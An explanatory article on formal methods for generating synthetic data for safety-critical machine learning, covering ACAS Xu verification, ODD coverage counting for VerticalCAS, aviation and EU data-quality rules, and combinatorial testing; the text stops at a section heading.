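# Formal methods for generating synthetic data for safety-critical machine learning

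## What it means to generate data formally

Formal methods are computer science techniques that state requirements in a language with exact meaning and reason about them by proof, constraint solving or exhaustive enumeration. Chip designers use them routinely, and software engineers use them to find bugs and security holes. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have also used them to generate synthetic data for machine learning systems in safety-critical settings such as aircraft and cars. Synthetic data are inputs, usually with labels, that are computed or rendered by a program rather than recorded from the world. When a formal method generates the data, they also have an exactly defined property, for instance that they contain every combination of conditions on a given list, or that each input makes a particular model fail.

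### Why recorded data miss the dangerous cases

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples that pair an input with the desired output (the label), measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Engineers then run the model on test data, which are examples kept out of training, and use its error rate to estimate how it will perform in use. This estimate applies only to conditions that the test data contain, so if neither the training data nor the test data include an icy runway, a test score of 99 percent doesn't measure how the model will perform on one.

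Training examples serve as the functional specification of a learned component, in place of the written one that a conventional component has. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of, say, camera image and laser scan.

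Real data is scarcest for dangerous conditions. An event that occurs once in 100,000 hours of operation yields about ten examples in a million hours of recording, and a learning algorithm that minimizes average error tends to sacrifice accuracy on those ten to improve it on common cases. Such events, like two aircraft flying at each other at full speed, are also costly or unsafe to stage, so developers often have to simulate them. This creates a simulation-to-reality gap, meaning that a model may behave differently on synthetic inputs than on the real inputs they represent.

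### The collision-avoidance network

Much of this literature uses the same example, an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic was a table of 600 million scores, one for each possible advisory in each of 120 million encounter states. A program computed the scores by dynamic programming, a method that works out the best action now from the values of the states it can lead to. The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce it.

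Julian and colleagues found that the network's agreement with the table depended heavily on the loss function. With ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Its scores were close to the table's, but the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. When they put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking, agreement rose to between 90 and 94 percent.

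A later version splits the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ and angle θ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

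The training data here are already synthetic, since a program computed all of them. The example is also simpler than most. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which studies related open-source networks, describes the task as compressing a known function without generalizing, and so uses the same table for training and checking. A camera-based system has no such table, so the correct answer for each new image has to come from another source.

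The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, expressed as parameters with ranges and constraints. For a car, these include weather, lighting and road type. For collision avoidance, the simplest choice is the network's own inputs and their ranges. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses this definition but notes that an ODD normally includes scenery and environment as well.

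A specification states precisely which inputs are allowed and which outputs are acceptable for them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten for the ACAS Xu networks. One covers an intruder dead ahead and closing, with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

> If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the best score.

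Reluplex is a verifier, a program that proves that a network meets a specification on a whole set of inputs, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the "if" part of the specification but whose output violates the "then" part. Because these networks consist of weighted sums and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the search amounts to solving a system of linear equations and inequalities with many either-or cases. If the system has no solution, the specification holds.

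All three outcomes occurred. The head-on specification held on all 42 networks to which it applied. On a specification about distant and slow intruders, Reluplex finished on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. A third specification covered an intruder behind and to the right, with a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory. In that situation the network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither, contrary to the lookup table.

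Rounding error can make such results wrong. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error are not a guarantee. The specification can also be wrong. They found that 35 networks violated one property, but later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory.

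Falsification searches for counterexamples by running the system, but finding none does not prove that none exist. Earlier certification work had put collision avoidance logic through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of simulations leaves inputs between them untested. Even so, simulations had already exposed the same "weak left" discrepancy that Reluplex confirmed. Falsification can also handle specifications that involve more than a single network at a single instant. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) studies the closed loop, in which the networks repeatedly steer an aircraft whose motion follows differential equations. The requirement is that no collision results, and the prototype failed it.

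### Three things that "formal" can mean

Researchers generate data formally in three ways, depending on whether the guarantee applies to the data set, a single input, or the model's failure.

Enumeration finds and fills gaps in a data set. The engineer divides each ODD parameter into bins, lists every combination of bins, removes those that cannot occur or do not matter, and generates scenarios for the remaining combinations that contain no data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to VerticalCAS, which advises aircraft on climbing and descending. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had introduced VerticalCAS as an open-source stand-in for the real ACAS X logic. The 2026 paper excludes, for example, an intruder 1,500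 feet above with ten seconds to go, because an aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can climb or descend only about 530 feet in that time.

The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining cells. A low figure was to be expected because the simulations had served other purposes, but it shows that the volume of data is a poor indicator of coverage. Stefani and colleagues describe how to turn the empty cells into new scenarios but do not report doing so. They also stress that a filled cell shows only that a test exercised the condition, not that the model behaved correctly.

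Constrained sampling guarantees that every generated input obeys rules written by the engineer. These rules may permit disconnected sets of values. For example, one ACAS Xu specification applies only to intruders that are not ahead of the aircraft, which restricts the angle θ to two separate intervals, 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduces a neural network layer that enforces any combination of linear inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". For a single variable, the layer leaves a valid value alone and moves an invalid one to the nearest permitted boundary, so θ = 0.5 would become 0.7. With several variables, it corrects them one at a time, having computed beforehand which earlier choices leave valid values for the later ones. The output provably satisfies the rules, but the rules may not capture everything that makes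 an input realistic, so an input can obey every inequality and still describe an encounter that no aircraft will ever meet.

Counterexample generation needs a trained model and a specification, and produces inputs on which the model demonstrably violates the specification, such as the "weak left" input. Labelling that input with the lookup table's advisory turns it into a training example. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix the discrepancy but did not report whether it did. Counterexamples are specific to one version of a model, so after retraining the old ones may be harmless and new ones may exist elsewhere.

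The generative models that most people associate with synthetic data do none of this by default. They train on existing records and produce new ones with a similar distribution, without a specification to satisfy. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) points out that standard generative models for tabular data aren't guaranteed to respect even simple background knowledge, such as the rule that a patient's maximum hemoglobin level must be at least as high as the minimum. Stoian and Giunchiglia measured how often such models break known rules. In 13 of 25 scenarios, more than half of the generated rows violated them, and in five scenarios every row did. At those rates, discarding the invalid rows can leave little or no data.

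Imitation has another drawback for safety work. A model that faithfully reproduces the distribution of its records also reproduces their gaps, so situations that are rare in the records stay rare in the output. However, the boundary between imitation and formal generation is not sharp. Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer sits inside an imitating model, and adding it made the synthetic data more useful for training other models, improving F1, a standard score for classifiers, by up to 21.4 percent.

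### A question taken over from circuit testing

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) discuss five obstacles to provably correct AI systems. Under the heading of computational tools, they ask whether formal methods can "systematically generate training and testing data" for learned components.

Generating data formally has precedents. Engineers who test a circuit in simulation use a solver to draw random inputs that satisfy the circuit's input rules. Security researchers use related tools to compute inputs that exploit flaws in ordinary software. Both practices raise confidence in the system without proving it correct.

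In machine learning, developers can also train on the generated tests. This makes generating them harder, because a learning algorithm responds to the whole collection, while a circuit tester needs only one input that exposes a bug. Seshia and colleagues therefore ask for an ensemble of data that is "realistic" and meets constraints on its distribution. If a developer added a million variants of the "weak left" failure to the ACAS Xu training set, the network might get worse at ordinary encounters because the failure would be overrepresented, even if every variant were valid and correctly labeled. Realism also matters for testing. Seshia and colleagues warn that if a model of the environment permits far more than can really happen, it produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

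They proposed control improvisation as a possible answer. This is a class of randomized algorithms that generate inputs under three conditions. A hard constraint defines which inputs are legal, a soft constraint governs how closely they must resemble real examples, and a randomness requirement limits how the generator may distribute its output. They considered the theory to be at an early stage. They also recommended falsification as a source of training data. Because nobody can write an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, they advised writing the specification for the whole vehicle, for example by requiring that it keep a minimum distance from every object, and leaving the camera's classifier out of the formula.

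### Where research effort has gone

Most later work on formal methods for machine learning took a different direction. In February 2026, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed peer-reviewed experiments from 2020 to mid-2025 in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. From 916 papers in four digital libraries, they kept 46 and sorted them into eight categories, none of which is data generation. Twelve studies compute bounds on a network's possible outputs for a given set of inputs. Eleven translate the network and its specification into logical formulas for a solver, as Reluplex does, and nine use model checking, which explores the states of a simplified model of the system. Seven monitor systems while they run, and four use integer programming. The other three categories contain one study each.

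Nearly all of these studies begin after training ends. Newcomb and Ochoa name two exceptions, both in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Many of the tools they describe return counterexamples whenever a proof fails, so they already produce a good deal of potential training data. Few of the studies use it for training, and Newcomb and Ochoa list loops that join training and verification among their priorities for future research.

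Their search required the words "testing" or "traditional verification" along with a term such as "safety-critical", left out preprints, and excluded papers that don't name formal methods or formal verification. It could easily have missed a paper on sampling from constraints. Newcomb and Ochoa themselves cite a 2022 survey by Krichen and colleagues that covers formal methods for data preparation. The review is therefore good evidence of what verification researchers have concentrated on, but much weaker evidence that formal data generation hardly exists. The National Academies, who approached the matter from safety engineering, nevertheless put a related need first in their list of research gaps: better tools for specifying what data a learned component requires and for collecting data that meet those requirements.

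## What rules and standards require of training and test data

Regulators normally approve a safety-critical system because its developer has written down what it must do and shown that it does it. When examples take the place of written requirements, the examples themselves need requirements. Aviation engineers call these data quality requirements (DQRs). They are the written properties that training, validation and test data must have, such as accuracy, traceability, completeness and representativeness. (Developers use validation data, a third set, to choose settings such as the number of layers in a network.)

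*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes DO-178, the standard for airborne software, and DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical data, as insufficient for AI because development now starts from data instead of requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has been working on a replacement and published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and excludes systems that keep learning in service. Many of its numbered objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods the agency expects to accept.

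### Learning assurance in European aviation

The agency calls its process learning assurance. Developers define the ODD and the DQRs, prepare the data, train the model, and test it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again. A final step checks that the earlier checks were adequate.

Under objective DA-03, the developer lists the parameters of the ODD. These include sensor properties, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. EASA treats both the ranges and the distribution of the parameters as part of the ODD.

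Under Objective DA-04, the developer defines data quality requirements (DQRs), starting from ED-76A, the European counterpart of DO-200B. For each type of data, the developer specifies accuracy, resolution, format, label quality, protection against corruption, and traceability to the origin. They also specify what makes the data sets complete and representative, and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be. The DQRs may be stricter for more critical systems. For a low-criticality application, the agency might accept some overlap between training and test data.

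Developers check the data against these requirements under objective DM-07. DM-08 adds a final check, which includes whether the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under LM-16, the performance evaluation of the trained model should cover all pairs of ODD parameters, and the evidence of the model's stability should cover the whole ODD. Stability is the aviation term for local robustness, meaning that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. In symbols, if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, where f is the model and δ and ε are chosen tolerances.

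These objectives set no numerical threshold for completeness or representativeness. EASA defines a data set as complete if it covers the ODD "sufficiently (i.e. as specified in the DQRs)", and the developer writes the DQRs, so the developer must choose the figure. The VerticalCAS simulation data, which covered only 2.6 percent of the cells, would neither pass nor fail on this definition alone. One suggested method, similar to the VerticalCAS enumeration, is to divide the ODD into boxes of a size the developer chooses and count the data points in each. EASA adds that any assessment must be made case by case, use several methods, and in most cases rely heavily on expert judgment.

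Coverage of all pairs is the most concrete of these demands, but it is far weaker than coverage of every combination. Suppose an ODD has six parameters, each divided into ten bins. There are a million combinations of bins but only 1,500 pairs, because each of the 15 pairs of parameters has 100 pairs of bins. Each test covers 15 pairs of bins, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all. Those tests can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a wet runway, low sun and a crosswind.

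Representativeness matters partly because of objective LM-04, which asks for a bound on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One classical bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

> gap < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ (not the δ used above) is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With a million examples, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.23, so a model with a 1 percent training error could have an error of up to 24 percent in use. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for large neural networks, and suggests using a large test set to get bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity.

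Both kinds of bound assume that the examples are drawn independently from the conditions of use. Inputs that an engineer generates to fill particular gaps don't meet this assumption, so counting a million of them in n doesn't tighten the guarantee by the amount the formula gives.

### Where synthetic data are allowed

If a data set is incomplete or unrepresentative, EASA explicitly allows developers to alter existing examples, for instance by rotating or cropping images, or to add synthetic data from models, digital twins (detailed simulations of particular physical systems) or virtual sensors. Synthetic data must meet the same data quality requirements (DQRs) as any other data, and EASA's passage on synthetic data doesn't include a separate test of realism.

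Under those DQRs, the agency wants every operation between the source and the final data set to be reproducible, so a developer using generated data would have to record the generator's version, settings and random seed. The agency also lists reliance on a single source as a cause of error. Images from one simulator all have a single source, however many there are, and a mistake in how it draws rain will affect every rainy image.

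The guidance is stricter about test data. EASA says the test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of safe flight. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which approximate the behavior of a more complex system and may be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. The ACAS Xu network seems to fit this exception because it approximates a computed table, but a network that finds runways in camera images would not.

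In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data point with the training or validation sets. This is a weak condition for generated data, because two images rendered a fraction of a second apart in the same simulated landing count as different data points. The agency's definition of independence also includes "a certain level of statistical independence", but does not quantify it. It would be sensible to split the data by scene, and perhaps by simulator, rather than by image.

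Repeated testing can also compromise independence. EASA warns that if a developer changes the training data because a model performed poorly on the test set, that test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one. This affects anyone who generates training data from observed failures, because success on a test that guided the choice of training examples is weaker evidence that the model will cope with unfamiliar inputs.

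Objective LM-13, on robustness in adverse conditions, explicitly describes counterexample generation. Developers can use optimization tools to search for inputs that make the model fail, add those inputs to the data set, and retrain. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective but describes them as currently limited to local evaluations, which examine the neighborhood of particular inputs rather than the whole ODD. EASA does not say how many counterexamples to add, so the developer has to manage the risk, raised by Seshia and colleagues, that added data may distort the distribution.

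### What the MLEAP project found

EASA started the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that sells formal analysis of AI systems. Presenting the results, EASA (2024) noted that completeness and representativeness often go unaddressed and that few tools exist specifically for assessing them.

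*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties. The factors fall into three groups: the technical requirements that shape the ODD, the development process, and other aspects of data quality. The researchers reviewed more than 80 references and chose methods to test, first on small, simple data sets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on aviation data. The aviation tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions using ACAS Xu.

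No method could isolate even a few of the factors. Most of the tools had been built for other purposes, and Galibert and colleagues say that all of them give "fuzzy" information and depend on rigorous expert analysis. They obtained results for tables and images, but the methods they tried on speech embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize recordings) gave nothing useful. They still found the results encouraging and dismissed few methods, but concluded that no single method is enough for any particular problem. They say their selection of methods is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

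Their main recommendation is to assess data both before training, using the ODD to decide what to collect, and after training, using the model's behavior to decide how to adjust the data set. Two of the formal approaches to data generation correspond to these steps, since enumeration starts from the ODD and counterexample search starts from the trained model. The finding that no method suffices alone supports using both. Enumeration can miss a weakness inside a cell that already contains data, and counterexample search does not show which conditions the data set lacks.

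EASA defines terms that developers can use for rare cases. An edge case is rare on one ODD parameter, and a corner case is rare on at least two. An infeasible corner case lies outside the ODD because the system isn't meant to handle it. A novelty lies inside the ODD as written, but would fall outside if the developer had included a missing parameter. For example, if a camera system's ODD lists fog and brightness but omits dirt on the lens, an image taken through a dirty lens is a novelty. A generator that enumerates only the listed parameters will never produce such an image deliberately, even if it covers every combination of their values.

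Galibert and colleagues also distinguish the levels at which an image can change: pixels, domain, objects, scene and scenario. The level affects which formal tool is suitable. Bounds on pixel values are easy to write as inequalities for a verifier, while a change to the scene, such as moving a truck onto the runway, usually requires a program to render the new image.

### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and, according to EASA, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Public consultation lasted three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework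 to the regulations of individual aviation domains (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

The September 2026 paper still describes the first notice as a proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase from 2024 to 2027. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a proposed third issue of its guidance, the concept paper, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, which may operate without a person present.

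A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aviation. EASA expects to refine its means of compliance for DQRs as the group's work progresses, so some of the detail missing from the concept paper could come from industry. For now, EASA suggests that authorities ask open-ended questions, such as how developers selected and labeled their data sets and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

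### The AI Act, road vehicles and medical devices

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The Act therefore does not require data to be perfectly representative or complete. Developers must also document the origin of the data, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. They must consider the geographical, contextual, behavioral and functional setting in which the system will operate.

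Article 10 of the EU AI Act mentions synthetic data only in connection with privacy. A developer may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The article sets no separate conditions for how realistic synthetic data must be, but its general requirements apply to any data set used for training, validation or testing.

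The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the application date for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, the Act amends the laws for those sectors so that future rules take its requirements into account, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

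For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It defines a life cycle for data sets that covers requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, much like that of any other safety-related component. Developers derive the required properties of the data from the safety requirements of the vehicle function.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in general, and its second part defines measures for it. The completeness measures mainly count missing items, such as empty fields, absent records and missing labels. This differs from the completeness required in aviation. A table of landings with no empty fields could score perfectly on a measure of missing values yet contain no landings in fog. Developers who cite both texts therefore need to specify which kind of completeness they mean.

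Medical regulators put more weight on patients than on operating conditions. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, such as age, sex and ethnicity, should be "sufficiently represented in a sample of adequate size". Another is that training and test sets should be independent, with shared patients, hospitals and methods of data acquisition considered as possible sources of dependence. The principles do not mention synthetic data, but the independence principle clearly applies to it. Test images from a generative model trained on a hospital's patient data are not independent of a diagnostic model trained on data from the same patients.

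| | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | EU AI Act, Article 10 | FDA joint principles, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance | Law, applied in phases | Guidance |
| Completeness | Sufficient coverage of the ODD, as the DQRs specify | "To the best extent possible" for the intended purpose | No separate requirement |
| Representativeness | Key characteristics distributed much as in use | "Sufficiently" representative | Intended patients sufficiently represented |
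| Synthetic data | May fill gaps and supplement real test data | Mentioned as an alternative to sensitive personal data | Not mentioned |
| Test data | No data points shared with training in safety-related uses | Same quality criteria as training data | Independent of training data, including by patient and site |
| Numerical threshold for data coverage | None | None | None |

### Representative but not complete

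Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose a landing system must handle ten weather conditions, one of which occurs in only one landing in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 real landings is representative because it follows the distribution of conditions in operation. But it has about a 90 percent chance of containing no example of the rare condition, which would make it incomplete.

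Suppose the developer generates 1,000 landings for each of the ten conditions. This data set is complete at the chosen resolution, but the rare condition makes up 10 percent of it, 10,000 times its real share. A model that fails on 50 percent of landings in the rare condition and 1 percent in each of the others would have an average error of 5.9 percent on this data set but about 1 percent in use.

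Developers can correct the average by weighting each condition by its real frequency:

> error in use = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₁₀e₁₀

Here p is how often a condition occurs in use, and e is the model's error rate in that condition. The correction works only if the developer knows the frequencies and the error rates measured on synthetic landings also hold for real ones. The corrected average of 1 percent also hides the 50 percent failure rate, so a safety assessment needs the error rate for each condition as well as the average.

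Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows a combination of data sets to meet its criteria jointly, so a developer could pair a representative set of recordings with a synthetic set that fills the gaps. EASA, by contrast, asks for particular attention to the completeness and representativeness of each of the training, validation and test sets. On a strict reading, a single test set would need both properties. If that set were sampled at random, it would need about 300,000 landings for a 95 percent chance of including even one example of a condition that occurs once in 100,000 landings, and one example is not enough to estimate an error rate.

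MLEAP's speech recognition task shows that a large amount of data can fail on both counts. The system had to handle controllers with French and Chinese accents. The four open-source collections that EASA lists contain about 34 hours of recordings, with Czech, Slovak, German, French, Australian and American accents but no Chinese ones. More than half of those hours come from one collection of Czech-accented speech. Only Airbus's own 150 hours of recordings included both required accents.

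## How gaps in a data set are defined and found

Because regulators ask for complete data without setting a figure, developers need a definition of completeness that a program can check. The usual definition counts cells. A cell is one choice of bin for every ODD parameter, so if B₁ to Bₙ are the sets of bins for n parameters, the full set of cells is the product B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ. Once constraints have removed the impossible and irrelevant cells, coverage is the share of the remaining ones that hold data:

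> coverage = (remaining cells with at least one data point) / (remaining cells)

The data are complete at this resolution if coverage equals 1. Otherwise, every empty cell is a gap.

This definition describes an ODD by its parameters, which *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) recommends for aviation. Car makers more often describe an ODD by its scenarios, and *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) adapts the idea to scenarios. A scenario combines a motion model for the vehicle, motion models for the other road users and a description of the environment. Logical conditions exclude implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a highway. A support function maps each scenario s to supp(s), the set of data points that show it. The data are complete if supp(s) is never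 empty, and they have sufficient support if supp(s) always contains at least a minimum number of points.

Engineers can use the support function to find the data for a scenario or the scenarios that justify keeping an image. Rabe plans to test the scheme on three public driving data sets but has not yet reported results.

### From 55 million cells to 76,416

The VerticalCAS study by Stefani and colleagues shows how much depends on the constraints. They divided the network's five inputs as follows.

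| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude, h | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach, τ | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| **Total cells** | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Each altitude bin is 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. There are 55 million cells, so the 1.97 million rows of simulation data would cover only 3.6 percent of them even if every row fell in a different cell.

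Most of the reduction came from merging all the bins of each of two inputs into one. Stefani and colleagues did this for the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder always flew level in the simulated scenarios. They did the same for the previous advisory because it is used to keep the advice consistent over time and does not describe the encounter's geometry. Of the remaining 192,000 cells, 6,455 held data, a coverage of 3.36 percent.

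Two constraints then removed 60 percent of those cells. The first is the limit on how far an aircraft can climb or descend in the time left. Stefani and colleagues treat a vertical separation of less than 100 feet at closest approach as a near mid-air collision, so the largest altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict is:

> h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

With ten seconds left, h_max is 633 feet. At about 26 seconds or more, it is 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. This constraint removes about a fifth of the cells. The second constraint removes encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the aircraft is below the intruder and descending. These are half of the remaining cells, which leaves 76,416.

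Coverage fell to 2.62 percent because the constraints removed 60 percent of all cells but more than two thirds of the cells that held data. The constraints still save work by cutting the number of empty cells from about 186,000 to about 74,000.

A script lists every empty cell, and an engineer can convert each one to physical values, such as an intruder 300 to 330 feet above, a climb of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per minute and a τ of 20 to 21 seconds. The engineer then simulates an encounter with those values, adds the results to the data and repeats the count until no cell is empty. Filling every cell may take far fewer than 74,000 simulations, because one encounter can fill many cells as τ counts down.

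In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, the same group puts this loop after a check of representativeness, because they reason that data added to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. But adding data cannot empty a cell, so an earlier finding of full coverage would still stand. Filling gaps does change the distribution, so developers need to check representativeness again afterward.

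### Whether the constraints keep every dangerous case

Stefani and colleagues' reduction can discard safety-relevant combinations, although they describe it as conservative and write that it "discards no safety-relevant combination". Suppose the intruder is level and 60 feet above the aircraft, which is descending at 100 feet per minute with 20 seconds to go. The two are moving apart, so the second constraint removes the cell. But the aircraft will descend only 33 feet in that time, which leaves a separation of 93 feet, a near mid-air collision by their own threshold. The network might also wrongly advise a climb, and a test in that cell could reveal the mistake.

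The fixed vertical rate causes a similar problem. The ODD allows the intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, so the two aircraft can close at 6,400 feet per minute. Stefani and colleagues note that h_max must use the sum of both rates, which raises it from 633 to 1,167 feet at ten seconds. An intruder 1,000 feet above and descending at full speed would meet an aircraft climbing at full speed in just over nine seconds, but the 633-foot bound, which assumes a level intruder, excludes that altitude. The rule about diverging aircraft also fails, because a fast-descending intruder gets closer to an aircraft descending slowly beneath it.

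Merging the previous advisories can also hide failures. The discrepancy that Reluplex found in ACAS Xu occurred when the previous advisory was "weak left". If VerticalCAS had a comparable fault, a simulation with a different previous advisory would mark the cell as covered without triggering the fault.

These faults are in one set of constraints, which Stefani and colleagues present as a proof of concept, not in the definition of coverage. Correcting them would increase the number of cells. Keeping the diverging encounters would double it to 152,832, and also restoring the nine previous advisories would raise it to about 1.4 million, but the cells would still cover only level intruders.

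Exact constraints are also harder to find in other domains. For example, no formula determines which kinds of fog occur with which kinds of light, whereas vertical motion follows a simple law. Engineers can instead estimate from data how likely each combination is and drop the least likely ones. Stefani and colleagues allow this only if the certification authority agrees, since an unlikely combination can still happen. They also suggest merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that merging them hides no dangerous difference.

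### Covering pairs instead of whole combinations

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so full coverage soon becomes unaffordable. EASA's coverage of all pairs is one case of a cheaper target from software engineering, called combinatorial testing. It requires the data to contain every combination of values for any t parameters, where t is usually 2 or 3. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a data set D as:

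> CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

Here U_t is the set of all valid combinations of values for t parameters, and D_t is the set of those that appear in D.

Ten yes/no parameters, for instance, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. They form 45 pairs, each with four settings (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), so there are 180 pairwise settings. Six tests can cover all 180, as in this table, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

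| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each parameter is "yes" in test 1 and in two others, and no two parameters have the same three tests. Any two parameters are therefore both "yes" in test 1, and each is "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Together they are "yes" in at most five tests, which leaves at least one test where both are "no".

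The saving has a price. Each test contains 120 three-way settings, so six tests contain at most 720 of the 960 that exist.

Software engineers accept this loss because, in studies of conventional programs, including spacecraft and medical software, most faults came from one parameter or the interaction of two, but neural networks do not necessarily fail in the same way.

### Growing a vision data set

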